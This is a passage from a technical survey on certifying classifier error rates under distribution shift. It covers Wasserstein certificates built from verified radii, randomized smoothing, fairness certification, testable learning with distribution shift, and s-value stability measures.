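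The number of inputs close to the decision boundary determines how quickly the error rate rises with the radius. Suppose that the share of correctly classified inputs within distance $t$ of an error is $0.1t$. For order 1, a radius of 0.05 then adds 10 percentage points to the error rate, and a radius of 0.0005 adds 1 point. Shrinking the radius a hundredfold shrinks the increase only tenfold, which is why the error rate has no Lipschitz bound of the kind in the previous section.

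For a linear classifier, $d(x)$ is the score margin divided by the norm of the weights, so the worst-case error rate on a dataset is easy to compute exactly. Le and colleagues point out that for a neural network, the allocation is still easy once we know the distances, but finding them exactly can be difficult.

### Certified radii in place of distances

A pointwise verifier proves that the network correctly labels every input within distance $r(x)$ of $x$, so $r(x)\le d(x)$. We set $r(x)=0$ if the network mislabels $x$ or the verifier proves nothing. We then solve the knapsack problem with the certified radii $r(x)$ in place of the true distances $d(x)$. This never overestimates how far the adversary must move an input to cause an error, so the adversary can cause at least as many errors under the same Wasserstein constraint. The solution is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case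 error rate.

The dual form extends this argument from finite datasets to any reference distribution. For the zero-one loss, the adversary either leaves an input alone or pays $\lambda d(x)^p$ for a loss of 1, so the function $\phi_\lambda$ of the previous section becomes $\max(0,1-\lambda d(x)^p)$. Ho-Nguyen and Wright use this form of the dual, which they take from a theorem of Blanchet and Murthy. Since $\phi_\lambda$ can only rise when we replace $d(x)$ with the smaller $r(x)$, we get

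$$\sup_{W_p(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}Q(\text{error})\ \le\ \inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^p+\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(0,\,1-\lambda r(X)^p)\big]\Big\}.$$

For order ∞, the certificate is the share of inputs with a certified radius below $\varepsilon$. This share is 100% minus the certified accuracy that verification papers usually report, so the standard pointwise benchmark already gives a certificate for a Wasserstein ball.

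The classifier in the earlier example gets 5% of inputs wrong. If a verifier proves a radius of 0.5 for every other input, then for $\varepsilon=0.05$ and order 1, the bound is smallest at $\lambda=2$. The expectation is then 0.05, and the bound is 2 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 15%. For order 2, the bound is smallest at $\lambda=4$, where it equals 4 × 0.0025 + 0.05 = 6%.

| Radius of the ball | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order ∞ |
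|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15% | 6% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 9% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 55% | 30% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 85% | 69% | 5% |

If the nearest errors are at distance 0.5, these certificates are tight. If they are at distance 1, the true increases at radius 0.05 are 5 points for order 1 and 0.25 points for order 2, compared with the certified 10 and 1.

Certified accuracy at a single radius $R$ is enough for a cruder certificate. Setting $\lambda=1/R^p$ bounds the worst-case error rate by the share of inputs without a proof at radius $R$, plus $(\varepsilon/R)^p$. But this bound counts every input without a proof as an error. Suppose a verifier certifies 60% of the images at radius 0.5 and fails on 35%, and the network mislabels the other 5%. For $p=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is 42%. If a second run proves a radius of 0.1 for the 35%, the bound drops to 15%. Finding the largest radius that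 the verifier can prove for each image can therefore tighten the certificate.

The verifier's radius must also be measured in the same distance as the ball. Many verifiers limit the change in each pixel separately. A per-pixel radius of 0.1 is also a valid Euclidean radius of 0.1, because no single pixel changes by more than the Euclidean distance between the two images. To convert a Euclidean radius to a per-pixel radius, we divide it by the square root of the number of pixels, which is 28 for an MNIST image. If the ball allows label changes at a finite transport cost $c$, every correctly classified input is within $c$ of an error, so we must replace $r(x)$ with the smaller of $r(x)$ and $c$.

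The search in the previous section has to start again whenever the dual multiplier changes. A certified radius does not depend on the multiplier, so one radius per input works for every multiplier, Wasserstein order and ball size. The network also does not need smooth activations, provided that the verifier can handle it.

To cover a ball around the underlying distribution, we need the same allowance for a finite test set as in the previous section. If we fix $\lambda$ before looking at the test data, Hoeffding's inequality gives an allowance of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ for $n$ independent test inputs and confidence $1-\delta$. With 10,000 inputs and 99% confidence, the certificates of 15% and 6% become 16.5% and 7.5%. If we choose $\lambda$ on the same data, Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies, but we can use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error in the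 whole estimated distribution of radii. Because the quantity inside the expectation never rises with $r(x)$, this gives the same allowance of 1.5 points for all values of $\lambda$ at once.

### Attacks show how loose a certificate may be

An attack that finds an error near $x$ gives an upper bound on $d(x)$. Solving the knapsack problem with these distances gives a lower bound on the worst-case error rate, because every move leads to an actual error and the moves together stay within the Wasserstein ball. Suppose attacks find errors at distance 0.8 for the inputs with certified radius 0.5. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, the worst-case error rate then lies between 11.3% and 15% for order 1, and between 5.4% and 6% for order 2.

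Le and colleagues compute lower bounds of this kind in two stages. They first search for errors, starting from a correctly classified image. For each of the highest-scoring wrong labels, they take up to 16 steps in the direction that most improves that label's score relative to the correct label's. When they reach an error, they repeatedly halve the last step to get close to the boundary. They then use a linear programme to calculate how much probability to move to each error they found.

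The second stage makes the attack much stronger. Earlier attacks move each image to a single new point. One such attack reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 46.7% over a Wasserstein ball of order 2. When Le and colleagues widened the same attack's search and optimised the probabilities, accuracy fell to 31.4% at the same radius.

In the revised version of October 2026, they test 18 networks, most of them already trained to resist attacks. The table shows their accuracies as error rates, using the highest value from any attack they tried. Distance is the largest change in any pixel, and the radius is 8/255 of the brightness range for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

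| Network | Data | Error without a shift | Order 1, at least | Order 2, at least | Order ∞, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 6.3% | 71.5% | 57.4% | 26.2% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 15.4% | 87.1% | 74.8% | 44.5% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 34.6% | 100% | 95.9% | 72.3% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 47.1% | 100% | 97.4% | 74.7% |

These radii are common in pointwise verification, but they are far too large for a useful certificate of order 1. No sound method can certify an error rate below 71.5% for the first network, because an attack reaches that rate by moving about 65% of the images an average of at most 12/255 and leaving the rest unchanged.

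These results also give lower bounds on the worst-case error rate at smaller radii. For order 1, the worst-case error rate is a concave function of the radius, so at a tenth of the radius it must rise by at least a tenth as much. For the first network, this gives a worst-case error rate of at least 12.8%. For order 2, the worst-case error rate is concave in the square of the radius, and the same argument gives a lower bound of only 6.8%.

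The lower bounds may be far below the true values. No single attack was the strongest in every test, which suggests each one misses some nearby errors. Le and colleagues do not compute certificates for these networks, so the size of the gap is unknown.

### Why cross-entropy can rank networks backwards

Worst-case cross-entropy can rank two networks in the opposite order from worst-case error (Section 1). Le and colleagues prove this by constructing such a pair. Their construction uses two possible labels, a ball of order 1, and a reference distribution that always produces the same input.

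Network A is almost certain of the correct label everywhere except at one point, $1.01\varepsilon$ away, where the two labels tie. Le and colleagues count ties as errors, and the adversary can move 99% of the probability to that point, so the worst-case error rate is 99%. The cross-entropy at that point is only ln 2, or 0.693, so the worst-case cross-entropy is about 0.686.

Network B gives the correct label a probability of 50.1% on every input, so it makes no errors, but its cross-entropy is 0.691. A comparison based on cross-entropy would therefore favour the network with a 99% error rate. With ten labels, network B could be correct everywhere with confidence just above 10% and a cross-entropy of 2.3.

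The trained CIFAR-10 networks mentioned in section 1 show the same reversal, but only under attack, so we can't be sure it holds for their true worst-case values. A certificate built from certified radii avoids the issue because it bounds the error rate directly.

### Smoothed models

Certified radii require a verifier to analyse the network around each input. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, instead change the model so that it randomly alters each input, for instance by adding Gaussian noise, and runs the network once on the result. The accuracy of this smoothed model at $x$ is the probability that the network labels the altered input correctly.

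If two inputs are close together, their noisy versions have similar distributions. The smoothed model's accuracy at the two inputs can therefore differ by at most the total variation distance between those distributions. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate and two inputs at Euclidean distance $t$, this distance is

$$\psi(t)=\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{t}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

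the probability that a Gaussian variable lies within $t/(2\sigma)$ standard deviations of its mean. Since $\psi$ is concave, Jensen's inequality applies as it did for Chu's certificates in the previous section. If inputs move by an average distance of at most $\varepsilon$, the smoothed model's accuracy falls by at most $\psi(\varepsilon)$.

The drop is at most 4.0 percentage points for $\varepsilon=\sigma/10$, 38 points for $\varepsilon=\sigma$ and 68 points for $\varepsilon=2\sigma$. These bounds hold for every network, regardless of size. More noise reduces the possible drop but makes the images harder to classify.

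The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, not to the original network run without noise. It bounds the smoothed model's average accuracy but not the stability of any one prediction, so the model may give the same image different labels on different runs.

Kumar and colleagues also measure distance by natural changes to an image. A colour shift multiplies each of the red, green and blue channels by a power of two, then rescales the image so that its highest value is 1. The distance is the length of the vector of exponents, so doubling all the red values is a shift of 1. They add Gaussian noise to the exponents, and the same formula for $\psi$ applies because two colour shifts in a row are equivalent to one shift with the exponents added. With $\sigma=10$, one of the settings they tested, an average shift of 1 lowers accuracy by at most 4.0 points.

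For changes in brightness and saturation, the noise for each parameter is uniform between 0 and $a$, and accuracy drops by at most $\varepsilon/a$. With $a=12$, an average shift of 1 lowers accuracy by at most 8.3 points. The proof covers only changes that increase these parameters.

Each of these balls covers only the kind of change used to define its distance. If no colour shift turns one image into another, the colour-shift distance between them is infinite. A certificate for colour shifts therefore provides no guarantee against blur, or even against a colour shift combined with slight pixel noise.

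Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer ResNet. Computing a certificate from 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds. They plot most of their certified accuracies without listing the values, but they report an exact figure of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size. In that test, the smoothed model picks one colour channel at random and ignores the others. Rescaling that channel to a maximum of 1 removes any colour shift, so the network receives the same input for shifted and unshifted images. Their certificate for changes in hue does not depend on the radius either, because the model rotates all hues by a random angle before each prediction, which discards the information that a hue shift could change.

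The stated confidence of 99.9% probably applies only to a ball around the available images. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 images, so 100,000 samples must include repeats with fresh noise, and repeating an image adds no information about the distribution it came from. At an accuracy of 87%, the allowance for sampling error would be about 0.3 percentage points with 100,000 independent images and about 1 point with the 10,000 images in the test set.

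In another experiment, they added noise to the pixels themselves and compared the certificate with an attack on an ordinary network. The attack skips the images that would need the largest changes, much like the greedy adversary in the knapsack problem. The smoothed model's certified accuracy is well above the ordinary network's accuracy under attack, which shows that smoothing helped. But the two plotted curves are for different models, so the comparison does not measure how loose the certificate is.

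### A certificate for fairness

Per-input guarantees can also bound averages of quantities other than errors. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (Wicker, Piratia and Weller, 2023) studies whether a network gives similar outputs for similar people, such as two loan applicants who differ only in gender. A person's violation is the largest change in the output among people who count as similar to them. The certificate bounds the average violation over a Wasserstein ball around the data.

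If a person's data may move by a distance $t$, Wicker and colleagues enlarge the region around that person by $t$ and use bound propagation to compute an upper bound on the violation over the larger region. They then look for the division of the transport budget among people that gives the highest average bound.

The experiments used networks with two layers of 256 neurons, US census data and a ball of radius 0.1. For a network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, removing gender from the inputs gave an accuracy of 82.0% but a certified violation of 1.000, which is no guarantee. Training with the certificate as a penalty lowered the certified violation to 0.042 and the accuracy to 72.5%. On a smaller network, the gap between the upper and lower bounds widened to almost a factor of ten as the radius rose from 0.01 to 0.2.

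The calculation moves each person's data point to a single location, while a Wasserstein ball also allows the adversary to split the point's probability mass between locations. Le and colleagues note that a worst-case distribution for $n$ data points needs at most $n+1$ points, so at most one person's data point has to be split. With 1,000 people and violations between 0 and 1, adding 0.001 to the certificate accounts for that split.

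A more serious concern is that the certificate is valid only if the search finds the best division of the budget. Wicker and colleagues argue that it will because the violation bound for each person never falls as the region grows, but a sum of such functions can have several local maxima. In their check, the search results differed from a numerical optimum by up to 0.11, in both directions, though by less than 0.01 for networks trained with the certificate.

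The dual would avoid both problems. With the dual variable fixed, we only need to find the best distance for each person separately. Since the violation bound never decreases with distance, we can divide the possible distances into short intervals and, on each one, combine the violation bound at the far end with the transport cost at the near end. This gives a sound upper bound whether or not a search has converged.

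## Can data show that deployment lies inside the certified set?

A certificate applies only if the deployment distribution $Q$ lies in the ambiguity set $U$. Whether we can check this depends on the data we have from deployment.

With labelled deployment data, we hardly need a certificate. Suppose the 5% classifier makes 15 mistakes on 300 labelled inputs from $Q$. An exact binomial calculation puts its error rate under $Q$ below 9% with 99% confidence. The Hellinger certificate at radius 0.1 gives a bound of 12.9%, which holds only if $Q$ is in the ball. But labels are often expensive or arrive late, and sometimes we have to decide before deployment begins. A certificate is useful in these situations, where we have unlabelled inputs at best.

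Unlabelled inputs can't show whether the correct label for a given input has changed. For the inputs themselves, it is often easy to prove that $Q$ lies outside a set but much harder to prove that it lies inside.

### Moments

Moment sets are the easiest to check. For a quantity between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the average of 10,000 independent samples within 0.016 of the true mean with 99% confidence, and this error bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The bound grows slowly with the number of moments checked. For all 308,504 means and second moments of a 784-pixel image, the same sample gives an error of at most 0.030 in each, with the same overall confidence. These errors can add up across the covariance matrix, so a certificate needs a tolerance for the matrix as a whole.

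The quantities must be bounded. Suppose an input equals 1,000 with probability one in a million and is otherwise 0. Its variance is about 1, but 99% of samples of size 10,000 contain only zeros and give an estimate of 0. No statistical method can avoid this error without an assumption about the tails.

If the requirement concerns only the network's output, such as keeping a controller's commands within a safe range, anyone with a sample of deployment inputs can run the network on them and count the violations without checking moments. The moment certificate is more useful when only summaries of the inputs are available, for instance when a hospital shares the averages and covariances of its patients' measurements but not their records.

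### Divergences

By the data processing inequality (section 5), a divergence between $P$ and $Q$ is at least as large as the same divergence between the distributions of any statistic of the inputs. If night images make up 10% of the data under $P$ and 30% under $Q$, the Hellinger distance is at least 0.18, so $Q$ lies outside a Hellinger ball of radius 0.1 around $P$. We can also train a second classifier to tell the two sources apart. If it is 60% accurate on new images, half from each source, the total variation distance is at least about 0.2, allowing for sampling error.

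However, the distributions may still be far apart if this second classifier does no better than chance. Let $P$ be uniform over all $2^{784}$ black-and-white images with 784 pixels, and let $Q$ be uniform over a randomly chosen half of them. The Hellinger distance between them is 0.54. But a sample from $Q$ looks exactly like a sample from $P$ until an image repeats, which becomes likely only after about $2^{392}$ (or $10^{118}$) images. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) make the general point in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* that, even in simple cases, testing whether two distributions are close takes a number of samples that is exponential in the dimension.

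Real photographs are not uniform noise, so a method that assumes more about them may need far fewer samples. The guarantee then depends on that assumption. Weber and colleagues adapt their Hellinger bound to shifts that change only the class frequencies, and here the assumption does most of the work. If the images within each class stay the same, the distance between the joint distributions equals the distance between two short lists of class frequencies. We can even estimate the new frequencies without labels. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones, and that it flags 22% of the patients at a new clinic. If a share $s$ of them is sick, then

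$$0.9s+0.05(1-s)=0.22,$$

so $s=0.2$. If the share was 0.1 under $P$, the Hellinger distance is 0.10. But with $s$ in hand we can also compute the new error rate directly, $0.2\times0.1+0.8\times0.05=6\%$, which is more informative than the worst case over the ball.

For a right-or-wrong loss, the divergence bound depends only on how far apart the error rates under $P$ and $Q$ are. We can't measure that without knowing the error rate under $Q$, which is what we wanted to bound.

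### Wasserstein distances

Showing from data that deployment lies inside a Wasserstein ball is hard when inputs have many dimensions. In $d > 2$ dimensions, the order-1 Wasserstein distance between a distribution and a sample of size $n$ from it typically shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$. At that rate, with 784 pixels, going from one sample to a million multiplies the distance by $10^{-6/784}$, or about 0.98.

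Suppose the 784 pixels of an image are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A ball of radius 6.65 around an image has so little volume that a million such balls cover at most 1% of the cube of possible images. At least 99% of the distribution therefore lies more than 6.65 from every image in a sample of a million, so the Wasserstein distance between the sample and the distribution it came from is at least 6.5. For a sample of one image, the corresponding radius is 6.77. Neither sample is enough to determine whether $Q$ lies within 0.1 of $P$.

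Natural images vary in far fewer ways than noise does. If a distribution lies on a smooth surface of dimension $k$ inside the space of images, the rate is roughly $n^{-1/k}$ instead.

| Dimension $k$ | Error factor with a million samples | Samples for an error factor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.06 | $10^5$ |
| 10 | 0.25 | $10^{10}$ |
| 20 | 0.50 | $10^{20}$ |
| 50 | 0.76 | $10^{50}$ |
| 784 | 0.98 | $10^{784}$ |

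A low intrinsic dimension helps a lot, but it is another assumption about deployment, and a little noise makes it false. If a camera adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 to each pixel, two pictures of the same scene are about 1.6 apart. Below that distance, the images again fill all 784 dimensions.

As with divergences, proving that $Q$ is outside the ball is much easier than proving that it is inside. For any function with Lipschitz constant 1, the difference between its means under $Q$ and under the center of the ball is a lower bound on the order-1 distance. The sum of the pixels divided by 28 is such a function. If the average brightness rises by 0.05, the distance is at least $784\times0.05/28=1.4$.

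### Testing only what the predictor depends on

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan avoid estimating a distance altogether. Their model, testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), checks only those features of the deployment inputs that could affect a predictor of a chosen kind. The algorithm receives labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled inputs from $Q$. It either rejects or accepts and returns a predictor. In the simplest version, some unknown function $f$ from a given class labels every input correctly under both distributions, and two conditions must hold with high probability:

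- Soundness: if the algorithm accepts, the predictor's error rate under $Q$ is at most $\epsilon$.
- Completeness: if the inputs have the same distribution under $P$ and $Q$, the algorithm accepts.

$Q$ can be any distribution. An algorithm that rejected everything would be sound, but completeness rules it out. Completeness requires acceptance only when there is no shift, so an algorithm may still reject a harmless shift.

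The main method estimates the moments of $Q$ (averages of products of input coordinates) up to some degree, and rejects if any of them differs noticeably from its value under $P$. Otherwise it fits a polynomial $\hat p$ of degree $k$ to the training labels, which are 1 or −1, and predicts the sign of $\hat p$.

The proof needs two polynomials of degree $k$ with $p_{\rm down}\le f\le p_{\rm up}$ at every input, which are close together under $P$:

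$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[(p_{\rm up}-p_{\rm down})^2\big]\le\epsilon .$$

The squared difference between two polynomials of degree $k$ is itself a polynomial, of degree $2k$. Its average depends only on the moments up to that degree. So if those moments match, any two such polynomials that are close under $P$ are equally close under $Q$. Write $\lVert g\rVert_Q$ for the square root of $\mathbb{E}_Q[g^2]$. By the triangle inequality,

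$$\lVert f-\hat p\rVert_Q\le\lVert f-p_{\rm down}\rVert_Q+\lVert p_{\rm down}-\hat p\rVert_Q .$$

Since $f$ lies between the two polynomials, the first term is at most $\lVert p_{\rm up}-p_{\rm down}\rVert_Q$, which equals its value under $P$ and is therefore at most $\sqrt\epsilon$. The second term also equals its value under $P$, where $p_{\rm down}$ and the best fit $\hat p$ are both within $\sqrt\epsilon$ of $f$ and so within $2\sqrt\epsilon$ of each other. The two terms therefore sum to at most $3\sqrt\epsilon$. Whenever the sign of $\hat p$ is wrong, $\hat p$ differs from $f$ by at least 1, so the error rate under $Q$ is at most $9\epsilon$. For $\epsilon=0.001$ this bound is 0.9%, plus an allowance for the moments matching only approximately.

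The running time is roughly $d^{O(k)}$ for $d$ input coordinates, because there are about that many moments up to degree $k$. For 784 pixels, there are about 16 billion moments up to degree 4.

For halfspaces, which classify inputs by which side of a plane they lie on, Klivans and colleagues improve on using moments alone. They use the training data to locate the plane so precisely that only a thin region of inputs remains in doubt, then count how many deployment inputs fall in that region. If the plane is too far from most of the training data to locate, they use moments instead. With Gaussian training inputs, the combined method takes time $d^{O(\log(1/\epsilon))}$, whereas using moments alone takes at least about $d^{1/\epsilon^2}$.

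### From halfspaces to neural networks

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extend the approach to networks that predict a number. They measure error as the square root of the mean squared error and no longer assume that any function is perfect. If the algorithm accepts, the predictor's error under $Q$ is at most

$$\mathrm{opt}+\lambda+\epsilon .$$

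Here opt is the smallest error under $P$ of any network in the class, and $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of errors under $P$ and $Q$ of any single network in the class. The running times in the table hold when the training inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 and their high moments are not too large. The networks have depth $t$, $k$ neurons in the first hidden layer and weights bounded by constants, and the labels lie between $-M$ and $M$. "Poly" means at most some fixed power of the quantities in brackets.

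| Network class | Running time |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer of sigmoid neurons | $\mathrm{poly}(d,M,1/\epsilon)$ |
| A single ReLU neuron | $\mathrm{poly}(d,M)\cdot2^{O(1/\epsilon)}$ |
| Sigmoid networks of depth $t$ | $\mathrm{poly}(d,M)\cdot2^{O((\log(1/\epsilon))^{t-1})}$ |
| Networks of depth $t$ whose activations have Lipschitz constant 1 | $\mathrm{poly}(d,M)\cdot2^{\tilde O(k\sqrt k\,2^{t-1}/\epsilon)}$ |

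The last row includes ReLU networks. For depth 3, 100 neurons in the first hidden layer and $\epsilon=0.1$, the exponent is about 40,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the training inputs are unbounded but have light tails, the algorithm goes back to comparing moments.

For bounded inputs, Chandrasekaran and colleagues replace the long list of moments with a much shorter one. They draw reference inputs from both distributions and describe any new input by its similarity to each of them, as measured by a fixed function called a kernel. Let $\Phi$ and $\Phi'$ be the matrices of average products of these similarities under $P$ and $Q$. The algorithm accepts only if, for some small $\rho$,

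$$a^\top\Phi' a\le(1+\rho)\,a^\top\Phi a\qquad\text{for every vector }a,$$

which a computer can check by finding one eigenvalue. The difference between the fitted predictor and the unknown best one is, approximately, a weighted sum of these similarities. If $a$ holds the weights, $a^\top\Phi a$ is its mean square under $P$. So if the two predictors nearly agree on training inputs, they must nearly agree on deployment inputs too. The condition limits the increase in any direction but doesn't require $P$ and $Q$ to be close in any of the distances above.

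The sample sizes in the proof are polynomial but enormous. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and every other parameter set to 1, the formulas require at least about a trillion inputs from each distribution. The number actually needed is probably smaller, but the first row of the table does not give a practical method.

### Why testable learning does not certify a given network

The first obstacle is the labels, which can change while the input distribution stays the same. If every label flips, the algorithm must still accept, by completeness, and a predictor with 1% error on the training distribution $P$ is wrong 99% of the time on the deployment distribution $Q$. This is consistent with the theory because any function that is right under $P$ is wrong under $Q$, so for error rates the smallest joint error $\lambda$ is 1 and the guarantee doesn't limit the error. But we can't estimate $\lambda$ without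 deployment labels. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid an error proportional to $\lambda$, so even after the algorithm accepts, bounding the deployment error requires an assumption about labels.

The guarantee covers the predictor that the algorithm fits, which is a polynomial or a sum of kernel functions even when the class consists of neural networks. The proof can be extended to a network trained some other way if a low-degree polynomial approximates it throughout the allowed region. For networks with Lipschitz activations, the degree bound of Chandrasekaran and colleagues grows like $(WL)^{t-1}k\sqrt k/\epsilon$ on the unit ball, where $W$ is the sum of the weights after the first layer and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the activations. With $WL=10$ and the same depth, width and $\epsilon$ as before, this expression is about a million.

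Without such an approximation, matching moments may not limit the error rate at all. Let $P$ again be the uniform distribution over black-and-white images, and choose five separate blocks of 156 pixels. Suppose a network mislabels an image exactly when the number of black pixels is even in all five blocks, which a ReLU network of modest size can do. Its error rate under $P$ is $1/32$, or about 3%. Let $Q$ be uniform over the images it mislabels. With pixels coded as 1 and −1, $P$ and $Q$ have the same moments up to degree 155, but the error rate under $Q$ is 100%.

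Lower bounds show that the difficulty extends beyond one method. Klivans and colleagues prove that any TDS algorithm for convex sets with Gaussian training inputs takes time $2^{\Omega(d)}$, whereas some algorithms for learning without distribution shift have an exponent that grows only like $\sqrt d$. The same gap appears for monotone functions of binary inputs, which are functions whose output never falls when an input rises.

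The positive results also rely on assumptions about the training distribution. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that such assumptions are necessary. They compare TDS learning with PQ learning, in which the algorithm may abstain on individual inputs instead of rejecting the whole deployment distribution. They show that an efficient TDS algorithm for arbitrary training distributions would give an efficient PQ algorithm, even though abstaining on individual inputs seems harder.

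If a TDS algorithm rejects after receiving $m$ inputs, it has in effect detected a difference between $P$ and $Q$, so some test on a single input can distinguish them slightly better than chance. The reduction combines many such weak tests to divide the input space into regions. In some regions, the TDS algorithm accepts and its predictor is reliable. In others, nearly all the inputs come from deployment, and the new algorithm abstains. The remaining regions contain almost no deployment inputs, so the new algorithm can assign any label there.

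PQ learning of halfspaces was already known to be hard, so TDS learning of halfspaces must also be hard when the training distribution can be anything. This hardness result is conditional because it rests on a long-standing open problem in learning theory. Klivans and colleagues also showed that an algorithm can learn halfspaces efficiently, with no assumption about either distribution, if it can obtain labels for inputs of its own choosing before it receives the deployment data. For a trained network, that would correspond to paying experts to label selected inputs in advance.

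### The smallest shift that breaks a model

We could instead leave the radius open and ask how large a shift must be before the loss reaches an unacceptable level. Every smaller shift is then safe. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, do this for statistical findings, such as the claim that a treatment effect is positive. Their s-value is $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the data's distribution to one under which the estimated quantity is zero. A value near 1 means that a tiny shift can overturn the finding. For the mean of a quantity $Z$, the search over all distributions reduces to one number:

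$$s=\inf_{\lambda}\ \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\lambda Z}\big].$$

For a classifier, let $Z$ be the zero-one loss minus the error rate we want to avoid. With a 10% limit, the minimum for the 5% classifier is 0.98, which corresponds to the divergence of 0.021 in section 1.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler compute s-values for Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same fitted slope and the same p-value of 0.002, and obtain 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. The p-value, the usual measure of statistical uncertainty, therefore doesn't show how easily a shift could remove the slope. The kind of shift we allow can also matter more than its size. In the dataset with an s-value of 0.465, the value falls to 0 if only the distribution of the inputs may change and the relation between inputs and outcomes stays fixed.

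Based on their experience, they suggest treating an s-value above 0.6 as a warning, but note that the threshold should depend on the shifts one expects. An s-value of 0.6 corresponds to a divergence of 0.51, at which the 5% classifier's worst error rate is 38%. A claim that its error rate will stay below 10%, or even 30%, would therefore trigger the warning. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) similarly notes that very small arbitrary shifts can usually flip the sign of a parameter, and recommends restricting the class of shifts.

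An s-value computed from a sample is also an estimate, not a certificate. If a classifier makes no mistakes in 10,000 tests, the formula gives $s=0$, which would mean that no shift could raise its error rate to 10%. But the true error rate may be as high as 0.046%, in which case the s-value is 0.64.

Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, allow a shift to move inputs as well as reweight them. Let $\theta_1$ be the price of moving probability by a unit of squared distance and $\theta_2$ the price of reweighting per unit of Kullback-Leibler divergence. For the zero-one loss, the cheapest shift that raises the error rate to $r$ costs

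$$\sup_{h\ge0}\Big\{hr-\theta_2\ln\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\exp\Big(\tfrac{\max(0,\;h-\theta_1d(X)^2)}{\theta_2}\Big)\Big]\Big\},$$

where $d(X)$ is the distance to the nearest error, as in section 7.

Suppose that the 5% classifier's other inputs are all at distance 0.5 from an error and that the penalty coefficients for reweighting and movement are both 1. Doubling the error rate incurs a penalty of 0.021 by reweighting alone and 0.0125 by movement alone. The combination with the smallest penalty, 0.0109, raises the weight of the existing errors by about a quarter and moves inputs to make up the rest. A model that looks stable against each kind of shift separately can therefore be less stable against both together.

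As in section 7, replacing $d(X)$ with certified radii gives a sound lower bound on the cost. Blanchet and colleagues instead use gradient ascent to search for inputs that harm neural networks. If that search misses the most harmful inputs, the model looks more stable than it is.

Their experiments use the method to compare models and find weaknesses. On census data from California, they trained small networks with 16 hidden neurons to predict whether someone earns more than \$50,000. Training against moved inputs gave the most stability when movement was lightly penalised, and training that emphasises high losses gave the most when reweighting was lightly penalised. When only one feature could move at a time, both the network and a simpler logistic regression were sensitive to the feature that records whether a person is American Indian. The network's accuracy was 82% overall but 72% for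 the racial group on which it did worst, and training against changes in that one feature improved this group's accuracy markedly.

### Sets fitted to variation that we have seen

If we have data from many places, we can use the differences between them to learn something about how a new place might differ. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia, 2025) studies networks of clients, such as hospitals or phones, that keep their data private and report only their average loss. It treats each client's distribution as a random draw from a meta-distribution, which is a distribution over distributions. A new client from the same meta-distribution is another draw, so no distance between distributions is needed.

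Suppose that 100 hospitals test a classifier on 1,000 patients each and all measure error rates below 10%. The bound of Najafi and colleagues implies, with 95% confidence, that at most 20% of new hospitals have a true error rate of 16.2% or more. With 1,000 hospitals, the share would fall to about 7%, at a slightly higher error rate. The bound holds for every error rate at once. If we instead fix an error rate in advance, we can use the exact probability that none of the 100 hospitals exceeds it. At 16.4%, the share is then at most 3.6%.

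The number of hospitals matters more here than the number of patients, because even a million patients from three hospitals provide very little information about a fourth.

The assumption that new clients resemble old ones may fail, for instance if a company tests an app in Hong Kong and releases it in New York. Najafi and colleagues therefore allow the meta-distribution to shift too, within an f-divergence ball or, to cover new types of client, a Wasserstein ball. With a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.1, the share above the limit can rise from 20% to 39.5%, by the two-outcome calculation of section 5. They assume that the radius is known. Checking this assumption means showing that the new meta-distribution lies inside the ball, and there is usually even less data for that than for checking a single distribution. A company entering its second market, for example, has seen at most one shift.

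For images, a generative model could play a similar role. One could train it on pairs of images that show the variation of interest, such as the same street in sun and in snow, so that a few numbers control the change. A verifier can then treat the generator and the classifier as a single network and prove that the prediction stays the same for every setting of those numbers within a range. Estimating the distribution of these few numbers is much easier than estimating a distribution of pixels. But the proof covers only images the generator can produce. If its snow is unlike real snow, the certificate does not apply to real snowy images, and checking for this again requires comparing distributions in high dimensions.

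### How real shifts compare with worst cases

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022), in *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains*, measured both distances and accuracies for the same shifts. They used PACS, which contains images in several styles, including photographs and art paintings, and added corrupted versions. They trained classifiers on some styles and tested them on others.

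The Wasserstein distance here is between outputs of the network's last hidden layer rather than between pixels. The rest of the network is linear, so finding the nearest error is easy, whereas it is hard for a whole network. A distance of 1 is how far the training data must move for every input to reach its nearest error, so at that distance there is a distribution on which the classifier gets everything wrong.

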